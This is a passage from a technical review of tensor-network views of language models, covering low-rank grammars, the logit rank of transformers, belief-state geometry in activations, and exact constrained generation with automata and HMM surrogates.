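| Model | Aligned shape | Opposite shape |
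|---|---|---|
| Complete tree-gram | 1.847 | 1.805 |
| Without MLPs | 1.970 | 1.935 |
| Without normalisation | 2.567 | 2.025 |
| Without residual connections | 1.946 | 3.142 |

Removing the MLPs raises the perplexity from 6.3 to 7.2 for the aligned shape and from 6.1 to 6.9 for the other. The merges therefore account for much of the models' performance. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the MLPs, because the models without them had a higher rank to make up for the lost parameters.

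The models without MLPs still had normalisation and residual connections. When the researchers removed all three, the gradients at the start of training were close to zero, and they did not train that version at full scale. They did train a different kind of pure tree tensor network, a balanced Born machine with about as many parameters as the tree-gram. Its best loss was 3.36 nats, at n = 3. From n = 8 onwards it did little better than a model that uses only word frequencies.

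That is the closest result to a test of what Pestun and Vlassopoulos proposed, and it is discouraging. But the training may have caused the failure, since a larger horizon should not make an ideal model worse. The researchers used ordinary gradient descent instead of the sweeping methods that physicists developed for such networks.

### Trees learned from a task

Some neural networks learn from a task to choose a tree for each sentence, without seeing any correct trees. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, tested two such models, RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

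They compared the trees with the Penn Treebank using the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the model finds. If a sentence has eight phrases and a model proposes ten, of which six are correct, these shares are 60% and 75%, and F1 is 67. The table gives the accuracy of the best run on the MultiNLI task and the average F1 score over runs:

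| Source of the trees | Task accuracy (%) | F1 on the treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by ST-Gumbel | 69.5 | 19.0 |
| Learned by RL-SPINN | 67.3 | 13.2 |
| Random | 68.0 | 21.3 |
| Balanced | 68.2 | 21.3 |
| Learned from a parser's trees | 68.1 | 54.3 |

ST-Gumbel had the highest accuracy, but its trees matched the treebank less closely than random trees did. The model trained on a parser's trees had by far the best F1 score but no clear advantage on the task. A recurrent network without trees reached 69.1% accuracy.

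RL-SPINN learned to branch left in nearly every sentence, so its trees were almost chains. ST-Gumbel's trees were shallow, and those from two of its runs matched each other with an F1 of only about 50, compared with 33 for random trees. ST-Gumbel merged the first two words in 77% of sentences, which produced units such as "Kings frequently". Williams and colleagues suggest that shallow trees help because each word passes through fewer steps before the output. If so, ST-Gumbel benefited from its trees for a reason unrelated to grammar.

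### Grammars with a low-rank rule tensor

Grammar induction has been more successful at finding phrases. It fits a PCFG to plain text by maximizing the probability of each sentence, which the inside algorithm computes by summing over all its parses. Each sentence can have its own tree, but all sentences share the same rules.

The rules form a tensor T(A, B, C), the probability that phrase A consists of B and C. This is Gallego and Orús's MERGE tensor in its conditional form. With 250 phrase symbols and 500 word categories, it has 250 × 750 × 750, or about 141 million, entries. Yang, Zhao and Tu (2021), in *PCFGs Can Do Better*, made such a grammar practical by writing the tensor as a sum over an extra index l:

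T(A, B, C) = Σ U(A, l) · V(B, l) · W(C, l), summed over l

With 500 values of l, the three matrices have 875,000 entries. All entries are non-negative, and each row of U and each column of V and W sums to 1. Applying the rule to phrase A therefore amounts to drawing a hidden value l given A, then drawing the two parts independently given l.

In the toy language, a sentence consists of "he" and VP₁ with probability 0.6, or "they" and VP₂ with probability 0.4. Two values of l, one for singular and one for plural, reproduce this exactly. If l had only one value, the subject and the verb phrase would be independent, and "he never sing" would have probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.06.

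To combine two phrases, the inside algorithm multiplies one phrase's vector by V and the other's by W, multiplies the results entry by entry, and applies U. This is the same three-way merge that a tree-gram uses, apart from the constraints on the numbers. But a tree-gram applies different matrices at different places in a tree that ignores phrase boundaries, while the grammar applies the same matrices to every possible phrase in every possible tree.

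Yang and colleagues trained on Wall Street Journal text and scored the most plausible trees against the Penn Treebank:

| Trees | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random | 18.1 |
| Always right-branching | 39.5 |
| Low-rank grammar, 90 symbols | 51.4 |
| Low-rank grammar, 750 symbols | 57.7 |
| Best possible binary trees | 84.3 |

Binary trees cannot reach a score of 100, because some phrases in the treebank have more than two parts. The grammar found more noun phrases than right-branching trees did (75% compared with 24%) but fewer verb phrases (48% compared with 72%). English verb phrases usually run to the end of the sentence, so a model that always branches right finds many of them without learning anything.

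Some of the learned symbols had recognisable meanings. One stood for company names, another for phrases beginning with "a" or "an", and three divided prepositional phrases roughly by their preposition. In these grammars, the values of a bond correspond to kinds of phrase, although nobody labelled them. But only a few tens of the 250 phrase symbols appeared in the trees. *Probability Distribution Collapse* (2025) concerns a related problem, in which different symbols end up with almost the same rule probabilities. Such symbols give a bond more values but don't help it distinguish phrases.

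These results depended on neural networks as well as low rank. Yang and colleagues used neural networks to generate the three matrices, and when they trained the entries directly instead, F1 fell to about 30, below the right-branching trees. They could not explain why the neural networks mattered so much. Results also vary by language. Over nine other languages, the average F1 was 40.9, compared with 23.2 for right-branching trees.

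In *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing*, Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026) report the best scores so far in six languages, including English, Chinese and Japanese. Given a phrase's symbol, their grammar selects the phrase's two parts independently, so the toy language would need separate symbols for singular and plural sentences. In exchange, the grammar needs 99.94% fewer parameters for scoring rules than the model it builds on. It can also parse Japanese from single characters almost as well as from text already divided into words and word parts.

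### When prediction and parsing diverge

Models that predict text better sometimes also parse it better. As Yang and colleagues added symbols to their grammar, its perplexity fell and its parsing F1 score tended to rise. But Yamaki and colleagues cite findings that, within a single training run, the likelihood of the text becomes only weakly correlated with the accuracy of the trees as training progresses.

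One reason is that different trees can give the same probabilities. In the toy language, joining "never" with "sings" first requires a bond with two values, to record the verb's number. Joining "he" with "never" first also requires two, to record the subject's number. Both networks reproduce the probabilities exactly, so no amount of text from this language could show which grouping is right. A larger language gives more evidence. If "never sings" also occurs after many other subjects, and in answers such as "Never sings!", a grammar is simpler if it reuses one rule for the phrase. This may be why models that share their rules across positions and sentences find more syntax than those with separate tensors for each position.

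Another response is to train on something other than likelihood. Yamaki and colleagues got their best English result with an objective called SemInfo, which rewards trees whose phrases carry much of the sentence's meaning. SemInfo estimates this from paraphrases written by a large language model, since word sequences that recur across paraphrases are likely to be phrases. The improvement therefore depends on information from outside the training text.

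A model that can find the right structure may do so only by luck. In *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, Kemal and Lieck (2026) trained networks to compress sentences of two to eight tokens into one vector and then reconstruct them. The sentences came from an artificial grammar, so they could check whether each tree was valid. With the same data and settings, the share of valid trees ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the random seed. The networks that parsed best were poor at reconstructing the sentences.

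Kemal and Lieck reduced this problem by using agreement between runs. They kept the one-third of networks whose trees most often matched those of the others, took a vote among them on each phrase, and trained a new network on the resulting trees. On average, 93% of its trees were valid, compared with 42% for the best simple baseline. The procedure relies on successful runs finding similar trees and failed runs going wrong in different ways. The tree-gram routers show no such agreement, since the shapes they favoured overlapped less than chance would predict.

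## Do transformer language models have a small effective bond dimension?

A transformer's probability tensor, like any other, can be written exactly as a chain, even though transformers aren't designed with bonds. The smallest such chain is probably enormous. If the text a model generates has about as much dependence between blocks as Chen and colleagues estimated for real text, the middle bond for 1,000 tokens needs at least 2⁶⁸⁰ values. Yet the vectors a transformer computes for each token, called activations, contain only thousands of numbers. Researchers have looked for the smaller structure that makes this possible in the model's log-probabilities and in its activations.

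### The extended logit matrix

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied a matrix that needs only a model's outputs. Each row is a history h, the text so far. Each column is a pair (f, z), where f is a possible future and z a token that might follow it. The entry is

L(h; f, z) = log p(z | h, f) − the average of log p(z′ | h, f) over all tokens z′

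Subtracting the average, called mean-centring, does not change the softmax probabilities. The row for h contains the next-token predictions after every continuation of h, which is enough to generate text from h onwards. The rank of this matrix, over all histories and futures, is the model's logit rank.

With only the empty future, the rank cannot exceed the fixed width of the transformer's final vector, because a linear map computes the scores from that vector. Longer futures remove this limit. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens, and its final vector is a single number c that gives them the scores c and −c. Let c be 1 if the second half of the text repeats the first half, and 0 otherwise. For histories and futures of ten tokens, the columns for the first token then form an identity matrix with 1,024 rows, so the logit rank is at least 1,024, although the final vector has width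 1.

The full matrix is far too large to compute, so Golowich and colleagues sampled it. They took up to 20,000 passages from a data set, using half for histories of 50 to 200 characters and half for futures of up to 150 characters. For each future, they kept the 50 tokens most likely to follow it when no history came before it. The largest matrices had about 10,000 rows and 500,000 columns. They tested two sizes of OLMo, Llama, Gemma and the state-space model Mamba, with between one and seven billion parameters. The passages came from Wikipedia, scientific papers, code, mathematics and web pages. Keeping 200 tokens per future, or 50 random ones, gave similar results.

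### Why an exponent of one half matters

In every trained model, the i-th largest singular value fell roughly as i^(−α). The exponent α was 0.536 for OLMo-7b on Wikipedia and slightly above ½ for most other combinations of model and data. For an untrained OLMo-1b, it was 0.374.

The best rank-r approximation keeps the r largest singular values, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of the rest. Under the power law, the square of the ith singular value is proportional to i^(−2α). If α is above ½, the sum of these squares stays bounded, so a fixed rank achieves a given relative error for a matrix of any size. If α is below ½, the sum grows without limit, and the rank must grow in proportion to the number of rows, which increases exponentially with the length of the histories.

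This table extends the two measured power laws to compare the share of the squared singular values that a rank-500 approximation misses under each. Like the fits, it leaves out the largest singular value.

| Rows in the matrix | α = 0.536 (trained) | α = 0.374 (untrained) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 24% | 58% |
| 1 million | 40% | 88% |
| Unlimited | 61% | 100% |

A rank that does not depend on the size of the matrix can still be huge. With α = 0.536 and unlimited rows, an approximation would need a rank of about 4 × 10¹³ to miss only 10%. The exponent is also uncertain. Golowich and colleagues expect the power law to continue because smaller samples of the same matrix gave almost the same curve. But they also report that α tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, and 0.536 is not far above the threshold.

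They also turned the low-rank matrices back into next-token distributions and calculated the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the increase in loss from replacing the model with the approximation. For ranks between 5 and 500, the divergence fell as a power of the rank. There was no consistent power law for the untrained model. At a fixed rank, the divergence for OLMo-1b dropped sharply early in training and then rose slowly, so the fully trained model was harder to approximate than the model soon after the drop.

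Some of the structure clearly reflects the histories' subject matter. The row for a fragment about an airstrip in Nigeria was closest to the row for a fragment about a Canadian air base. When Golowich and colleagues shuffled the tokens of all the futures into nonsense, histories still combined in largely the same ways. The combinations also carried over from one trained model to another.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), a second paper by the same researchers, used a stricter measure and got a less favourable result. They generated 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens with OLMo2-1b and measured the average absolute error over the whole vocabulary. This error fell only in proportion to the rank to the power −0.1. Raising the rank from 5 to 500 removes about 37% of the error, and halving it requires a rank roughly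 1,000 times higher. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for learning a low-rank copy of a model, but its guarantee requires the error to fall much faster than this.

Both papers join independently drawn histories and futures, so most of the resulting texts change subject in the middle. The future alone then determines much of the prediction. The rank might need to be higher for coherent continuations, where details from the history matter more.

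### A recurrent model with a linear state

Golowich and colleagues prove that a low logit rank is equivalent to a simple kind of recurrent model. Its state x is a vector of d numbers, and it generates each token in two steps:

1. Draw the token zₜ from softmax(Bₜ xₜ₋₁).
2. Update the state to xₜ = Aₜ(zₜ) xₜ₋₁, with one d × d matrix for each token and position.

A language model over texts of length T has this form if and only if, for every t, its logit matrix for histories of length t has rank at most d.

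One direction follows from multiplying out the matrices. The scores after history h and future f are the state produced by h, multiplied by matrices that depend only on f. Subtracting their average is also linear, so the logit matrix is the product of a matrix with d columns, which holds the states, and a matrix with d rows. This argument would fail for ordinary log-probabilities, because the softmax subtracts the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is not linear in the state.

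For the other direction, we can choose d histories of each length whose rows span the rows of all histories of that length. The state is the list of coefficients that expresses the current history's row as a combination of these d rows. Appending a token z to each chosen history gives d longer histories, whose rows are combinations of the rows chosen for the next length. The coefficients of those combinations form the matrix Aₜ(z), and the columns for the empty future give Bₜ.

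The argument closely parallels the rank theorem for chains, but the two models differ in what they do with the state:

| | Matrix product state | Model of low logit rank |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix with low rank | Joint probabilities of pasts and futures | Mean-centred log-probabilities of the next token |
| Effect of a word | Multiplies the state by the word's matrix | Multiplies the state by the word's matrix |
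| Output | Probability of a whole future, linear in the state | Probabilities of one token at a time, through a softmax |
| Combining two pasts | Adds their probabilities | Adds their log-probabilities |
| Negative probabilities | Possible with signed entries | Impossible |
| Summing over missing words | Exact and fast | No general shortcut |

A transformer does not have this form by design, since its attention and nonlinear layers do not update a state linearly.

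### Low rank in one matrix and high rank in the other

Two histories have identical rows in the logit matrix exactly when their rows in the probability matrix are proportional, so the same histories are interchangeable in both. The two matrices can still have very different ranks.

Suppose a text describes a person and then lists that person's answers to a series of questions. Each answer is independent of the others. Anna answers "yes" with probability 1/3, Ben with probability 1/2 and Carla with probability 2/3. Whatever the earlier answers, the mean-centred log-probability of "yes" is −0.35 for Anna, 0 for Ben and 0.35 for Carla, and that of "no" has the opposite sign. All rows are multiples of a single row, so the logit rank is 1. The probabilities of the next two answers are:

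| | yes, yes | yes, no | no, yes | no, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Ben | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Carla | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

This matrix has rank 3. With more people and k answers, the rank rises to k + 1, so an exact chain needs larger bonds as k grows, even though the logit rank stays at 1.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose the answers come from one of two equally likely people, one who says "yes" 80% of the time and one who says it 20% of the time. This is an HMM with two hidden states, so a chain needs only two bond values. The following matrix gives the mean-centred log-probability of another "yes". Its rows are histories of zero, one and two "yes" answers, and its columns are futures of zero, one and two more:

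```
0.00  0.38  0.59
0.38  0.59  0.66
0.59  0.66  0.69
```

It has rank 3, and longer histories and futures raise the rank further, though the additional singular values are small.

The gap can grow exponentially with string length, as copying shows. For a random string of n bits followed by a copy of itself, an exact chain needs 2ⁿ bond values in the middle, one for each string. Golowich and colleagues show that a recurrent model of the kind above can reproduce the distribution to any desired accuracy with a state of only n + 1 numbers. The state stores each bit in its own place, and each position in the copy reads out one bit. For 20 bits, the chain needs 1,048,576 bond values and the recurrent model needs 21 numbers.

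A state of 21 numbers can therefore carry 20 bits, whereas a bond with 21 values carries at most 4.4 bits. The logit rank d is closer to the stored-state size in the L²M condition than to the bond dimension D. At 16 bits per number, 43 numbers could in principle hold the estimated 680 bits required for 1,000 tokens. Even a very low logit rank would not mean that a transformer's probability tensor has small bonds.

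### The belief state is the vector on the bond

The second line of research starts from what an ideal predictor would have to store. Contracting an HMM's chain up to the current word leaves a vector on the bond. Each of its entries is the joint probability of the words so far and one hidden state. Dividing the vector by its sum gives the belief state η, the probability of each hidden state given those words. A new word x changes it to

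η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

where T(x) holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and **1** is a column of ones.

The standard test case, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, a, b and c. With the parameters in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025), the belief starts at (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) and moves to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after "a". A second "a" moves it to (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), but a "b" instead moves it to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The three numbers sum to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible texts form a fractal.

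Inserting an invertible matrix on a bond transforms the bond vector linearly without changing any probability. A network could therefore store the same information in any linearly transformed version of the triangle, so linear regression is a natural way to look for it.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) were the first to do this, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer to predict Mess3 sequences and recorded its residual stream, the vector of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They then fitted a linear map plus a constant from these vectors to the ideal beliefs, and the fitted points reproduced the fractal.

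Several checks make a coincidence unlikely. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, however, the next-token probabilities alone determine the belief, so any good predictor has to compute something equivalent to it. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which generates two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. Some of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The transformer still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations agreed closely with distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) and much less with distances between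 next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The beliefs appeared only when the regression used all the layers together. The last layer can drop distinctions that do not affect the next token.

### Processes that no finite HMM can generate

A generalised hidden Markov model is a signed chain that uses the same tensor at every position and gives no sequence a negative probability. Riechers and colleagues call the normalised vector on its bond the predictive vector. This vector still determines the probability of every future, but its entries may be negative, so it is not always a list of probabilities.

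In the example of seasons and foods, the predictions filled a square. Three hidden states could not enclose it, but three signed values were enough. A disc is a more extreme case, because any polygon inside it with finitely many corners leaves part of it uncovered. Riechers and colleagues constructed a process whose predictive vectors lie in a disc, the Bloch Walk, by repeatedly measuring a single quantum bit. An HMM would need infinitely many states to generate this process, but a signed chain needs only three bond values.

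They trained transformers and three types of recurrent network on four processes:

| Process | Tokens | Signed bond values | Finite HMM | Finite quantum model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Bloch Walk | 4 | 3 | No | Yes |
| FRDN | 2 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Moon | 3 | 3 | No | No |

All the networks had four layers of width 64 and read eight tokens at a time. Riechers and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations of all layers to the predictive vectors, using cross-validation to prevent overfitting. They judged the fit by comparing angles between the mapped vectors with angles between the true ones. Untrained networks gave poor fits, but for transformers and LSTMs trained on Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon, R² was between 0.99 and 1.00.

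They also tested whether the networks instead encoded the belief states of a classical model that remembers only the last three tokens. The R² values were 0.42 to 0.56 for Bloch Walk and 0.36 for Moon. This alternative is rather weak because, for Bloch Walk, it has 64 states, many of whose beliefs are either identical or at right angles, which makes it a harder regression target than three numbers. A well-fitted HMM with a moderate number of states would have been a stronger alternative.

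Despite the title, these networks are classical. Their activations are real numbers of either sign, so they are not limited to hidden states with non-negative probabilities. In these experiments, the activations contained the bond vector of the smallest signed chain, whose dimension is the rank of the probability matrix. For such small processes, transformers therefore have a small effective bond dimension in the strict sense.

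### Exponentially many bond values in a few dimensions

Natural text involves many hidden variables at once, and when dependencies are independent of each other, their bond dimensions multiply. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested how a transformer handles this in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). They ran five processes side by side, three versions of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk, and gave each combination of the five outputs its own token. The resulting vocabulary of 432 tokens did not indicate that there were five parts.

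Each part needs three bond values, so a chain for the combined process needs 3⁵ = 243. Normalisation removes one dimension, so the predictive vectors vary in 242 dimensions. But if the parts are independent given the observed tokens, the combined vector is a product of five three-entry vectors, one for each part. Storing these separately loses no information and takes only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

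The transformer represented the parts separately, each in its own subspace roughly at right angles to the others. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its activations, whereas the combined representation would have needed 135. Models of width 480, which had room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

In another experiment, Shai and colleagues made the parts depend on each other in a way that no set of separate vectors could capture exactly. The transformers still learned separate vectors first, which made them less accurate, and added dimensions later in training.

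This result could explain the mismatch between thousands of activations and 2⁶⁸⁰ bond values. A text with 680 independent yes-or-no facts would need 2⁶⁸⁰ bond values, but a transformer could store each fact in its own direction and use only 680 dimensions. The number of activation dimensions therefore does not set an upper limit on the bond dimension. However, the facts in a real text are rarely independent, and the experiments used sequences of eight to about a hundred tokens.

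### Beliefs in pretrained models

Nobody knows the hidden states of natural language, so there is no ideal belief to compare the activations with. Three studies from 2026 approach this problem differently.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave the pretrained model Llama-3.2-1B a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions came close to the true distribution. When they varied the distribution's mean from 300 to 700, the model's activations moved along a smooth curve. Nine linear classifiers, each for a different mean, together identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. However, a classifier trained on two neighbouring means worked poorly further along the curve.

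Sarfati and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction often does not describe a belief adequately. This is compatible with a linear encoding of probabilities. In such an encoding, the point halfway between certainty that the mean is 300 and certainty that it is 700 represents doubt between the two, not a mean of 500, so a path through all the means in between must curve. When they moved activations in a straight line from one end towards the other, the predicted distribution became much wider on the way, as expected. The test shows that a pretrained model can track a hidden quantity it must infer from its input, but the inputs were lists of random numbers, which have none of the structure of sentences.

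Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in the activations of Gemma-2-9B as it read ordinary web text. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once, to get 16,384 features from one layer. Levinson then grouped features that pointed in related directions and found 13 groups whose activity fitted one of these shapes.

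A shape alone proves little, because several unrelated features can together cover it. Levinson therefore tested whether a token's position within the shape predicted the next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two tests, one near the corners of the shape and the other in its interior. The position has an advantage over a single feature because it consists of two or more numbers, but three randomly assembled groups had the same advantage and none of them passed.

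Levinson tried to steer a group only if a language model could recognise the kind of text at two or more of its corners, and only one of the five groups met this condition. Its corners corresponded to first-, second- and third-person text. Steering was scored on whether pushing the activations towards a corner produced the intended kind of text, and this group scored 0.42, while random groups scored up to 0.36. Levinson regards the results as preliminary and says they do not confirm that the model tracks beliefs.

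In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) avoided the problem of unknown hidden states by adding a known one. While Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea knew how each direction affected the next-token probabilities, and so could calculate the exact belief of an ideal observer after every token.

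A new transformer with 110 million parameters was then trained only on these documents. A linear map from its activations recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with R² = 0.49. The map identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

Most of this did not depend on knowing how the variable moves. Another transformer, trained on documents in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, still reached R² = 0.41 on the ring documents. The two models performed equally well before the first change of direction, when knowledge of the ring could not help. The difference of 0.08 is therefore the evidence that the first transformer used the rules of the hidden process, as belief updating requires, and did not only recognise each direction from recent words. The average activations for the eight directions also contained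 a ring. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted best, but it explained only 38% of the variation.

The fit is far below the near-perfect values for Mess3, partly because the planted variable affects each token only slightly. The planted variable also accounts for at most a factor of eight in the text's bond dimension. Everything else that Gemma carried from one word to the next multiplies the bond dimension further, and for those variables there is still no ideal belief to compare with a model's activations.

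## What can be computed exactly once a model is a tensor network?

If a model is a chain or tree of tensors with small bonds, we can answer many questions about its text exactly by summing over unknown words one tensor at a time. For a transformer, we can only estimate most of these answers from samples. Researchers can instead fit a chain to the transformer's output and compute the answers from the chain, but those answers are exact only for the chain.

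### Marginals, gaps and properties

The probability of an event is the total probability of all texts in which it happens. In the toy language, the second word is "never" with probability 0.4, and "he never sings" contributes 0.3 to that total. If a listener catches only the word "never", the probability that the subject was "he" is therefore 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Filling a gap in a text uses the words on both sides. Contracting the matrices to the left of the gap gives a row of D numbers, and contracting those to the right gives a column of D numbers. Multiplying the row by a candidate word's matrix and then by the column gives the probability of the completed text. With D = 50 and 10,000 candidates, this takes about 25 million multiplications. A left-to-right transformer has to reprocess the text after the gap for each candidate, because changing one word changes the probabilities of all later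 words.

| Question | Chain | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| How probable is this text? | One contraction | One pass |
| How probable is "never" as the 50th word? | One contraction | A sum over V⁴⁹ histories |
| Which word fills this gap? | One contraction from each side | V passes |
| Which words fill these two gaps? | As above, with a D × D matrix between the gaps | V² passes |
| How probable is a text with a given property? | One contraction, if a small automaton can check the property | A sum over all such texts |

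In their experiments on balanced brackets, Miller and colleagues used the same trained chain to generate strings and to fill gaps. On strings of length 50, more than three times the training length, the chain restored a missing character correctly 92% of the time, compared with 69% for a bidirectional LSTM that they trained separately. On strings of length 16, both were almost perfect.

### The probability of a forbidden phrase

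Suppose a program must not write "gets cold". A finite automaton, a machine that reads one word at a time and moves between a fixed set of states, can detect the phrase. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, give one with three states for this phrase:

- A: no part of the phrase has just occurred.
- B: the last word was "gets".
- C: the phrase has occurred.

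"Gets" leads from A to B. From B, "cold" leads to C, another "gets" leads back to B, and any other word leads to A. The automaton never leaves C.

The example language model is an HMM with two hidden states, "weather" and "other". In the "weather" state, it emits "gets" with probability 0.2, "cold" with probability 0.2 and some other word with probability 0.6. In the "other" state, it never emits "gets" or "cold". It starts in each state with probability 0.5, and after each word it stays in the same state with probability 0.9.

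To combine the two, we track pairs of a hidden state and an automaton state. This gives a new chain with 2 × 3 = 6 bond values. The table shows the probability of each pair after a given number of words, with the two C pairs added together:

| Words | Weather, A | Weather, B | Other, A | Other, B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0 |
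| 2 | 0.394 | 0.090 | 0.488 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.382 | 0.087 | 0.485 | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.362 | 0.082 | 0.476 | 0.009 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.445 | 0.008 | 0.149 |

The first word is "gets" with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The hidden state then stays at "weather" with probability 0.9, so the pair (weather, B) has probability 0.09. The second word completes the phrase with probability 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.018. Repeating the update up to the tenth word gives the exact probability that the phrase appears, 0.1485.

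If the words were independent but had the same frequencies, the probability would be only 0.087. The hidden state raises it because "gets" and "cold" both occur when the topic is the weather. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the calculation covers 10⁴⁰ possible texts in ten small steps.

A phrase of k words needs k + 1 automaton states, so even long phrases need few states. Combining separate requirements can take many more, because the automaton has to track all of them at once. Ten required two-word phrases, for example, need up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, states.

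The method also works on trees. The effect of a phrase on the automaton depends only on the states before and after it, so each bond of the tree must carry this pair of states along with its usual value. For a three-state automaton, this multiplies the bond dimension by at most nine.

### Sampling under a regular expression

A regular expression describes a set of strings using single symbols, sequences, alternatives and repetition. Miller and colleagues showed how to sample from a uniform Born machine on the condition that the output matches such an expression. For each expression R, they define an operation on D × D matrices that sums over all matching strings s:

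E_R(Q) = Σ A(s) Q A(s)ᵀ, summed over all s that match R

The sum can have infinitely many terms, but we can build it from the parts of the expression:

| Expression | Operation on Q |
|---|---|
| A single symbol c | A(c) Q A(c)ᵀ |
| R followed by S | E_R(E_S(Q)) |
| R or S | E_R(Q) + E_S(Q) |
| R repeated any number of times | Q + E_R(Q) + E_R(E_R(Q)) + … |

The last line is a geometric series whose sum X satisfies the linear equations X = Q + E_R(X). Setting Q = ωωᵀ and multiplying X by α on both sides gives the total weight of all matching strings. Dividing this by the total weight of all strings gives the exact probability that the model's output matches the expression.

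The sampler uses the same operations in two sweeps:

1. Moving from right to left, it computes a matrix for each part of the expression that sums over everything that may follow.
2. Moving from left to right, it updates a second matrix with the symbols chosen so far.
3. At an alternative, it weighs each option using both matrices and picks one in proportion to its weight.
4. At a repetition, it compares the weight of stopping with the total weight of stopping and continuing, and picks one at random accordingly.

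The chain that accepts binary strings with an even number of ones accepts only two strings that match the expression "1, any digit, any digit, 0", which are 1010 and 1100. At the second position, 0 and 1 have equal weight, so the sampler can pick either. If it picks 0, the third digit must be 1, because the weight of 1000 is zero. The right-to-left sweep has already ruled out digits that can't lead to a matching string, so the sampler never has to discard a string.

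Miller and colleagues prove that this procedure samples from the correct conditional distribution if each string matches the expression in only one way and the infinite sums converge. "Any number of a's, then any number of a's" violates the first condition, because a single "a" matches it twice, but any such expression can be rewritten to meet it. Multiplying the chain's tensor by a small enough constant ensures convergence, but makes shorter strings more probable. On average, the computation grows in proportion to the length of the expression and to VD³.

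One can also use these exact probabilities to compare groups of texts. Miller and colleagues suggest penalising a model in training for any difference between the probabilities of phrases such as "he cooks" and "she cooks". They tested the method only on email addresses, where every string sampled under the expression for valid addresses matched it.

### HMM surrogates for neural language models

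A surrogate applies these calculations to a model that is not itself a small tensor network. The approach began with Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, who trained an HMM with 4,096 hidden states on text generated by GPT-2 Large. Their system, GeLaTo, lets the transformer write the text and uses the HMM to look ahead:

p(next word | text, constraint) ∝ p_LM(next word | text) · p_HMM(constraint | text, next word)

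For example, suppose a three-word text must contain "gets cold". Under the HMM from the forbidden-phrase example, the probability of meeting this requirement is 0.212 if the first word is "gets", 0.032 if it is "cold" and 0.014 if it is anything else. If the transformer gives these options probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, multiplying them by the HMM's probabilities and rescaling raises "gets" to 42%. A system that only blocks impossible words would leave "gets" at 5%, because the phrase can still follow any first word. It would then usually have to force the phrase into the last two places.

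GeLaTo satisfied the constraint in every test on CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for a sentence containing three to five given concepts. If a word makes the constraint impossible to satisfy, the HMM's factor is zero and the system can't choose that word. With an HMM that imitates GPT-2 poorly, GeLaTo would still satisfy the constraint, but its sentences would be less natural. As the HMM's fit to GPT-2 improved during training, so did the BLEU score, which measures overlap with sentences written by people.

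GeLaTo handled only required keywords. In 2024, Zhang, Kung and colleagues extended the method to any constraint that a finite automaton can check, in a system called Ctrl-G. They used an HMM with 32,768 states, trained on five million texts generated by the seven-billion-parameter language model TULU2-7B. In a test of story writing with required phrases and lengths, Ctrl-G always met the constraints, while GPT-4 met them in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. But on continuations, people rated the quality of GPT-4's text higher, at 4.40 out of 5 compared with 4.08 for Ctrl-G.

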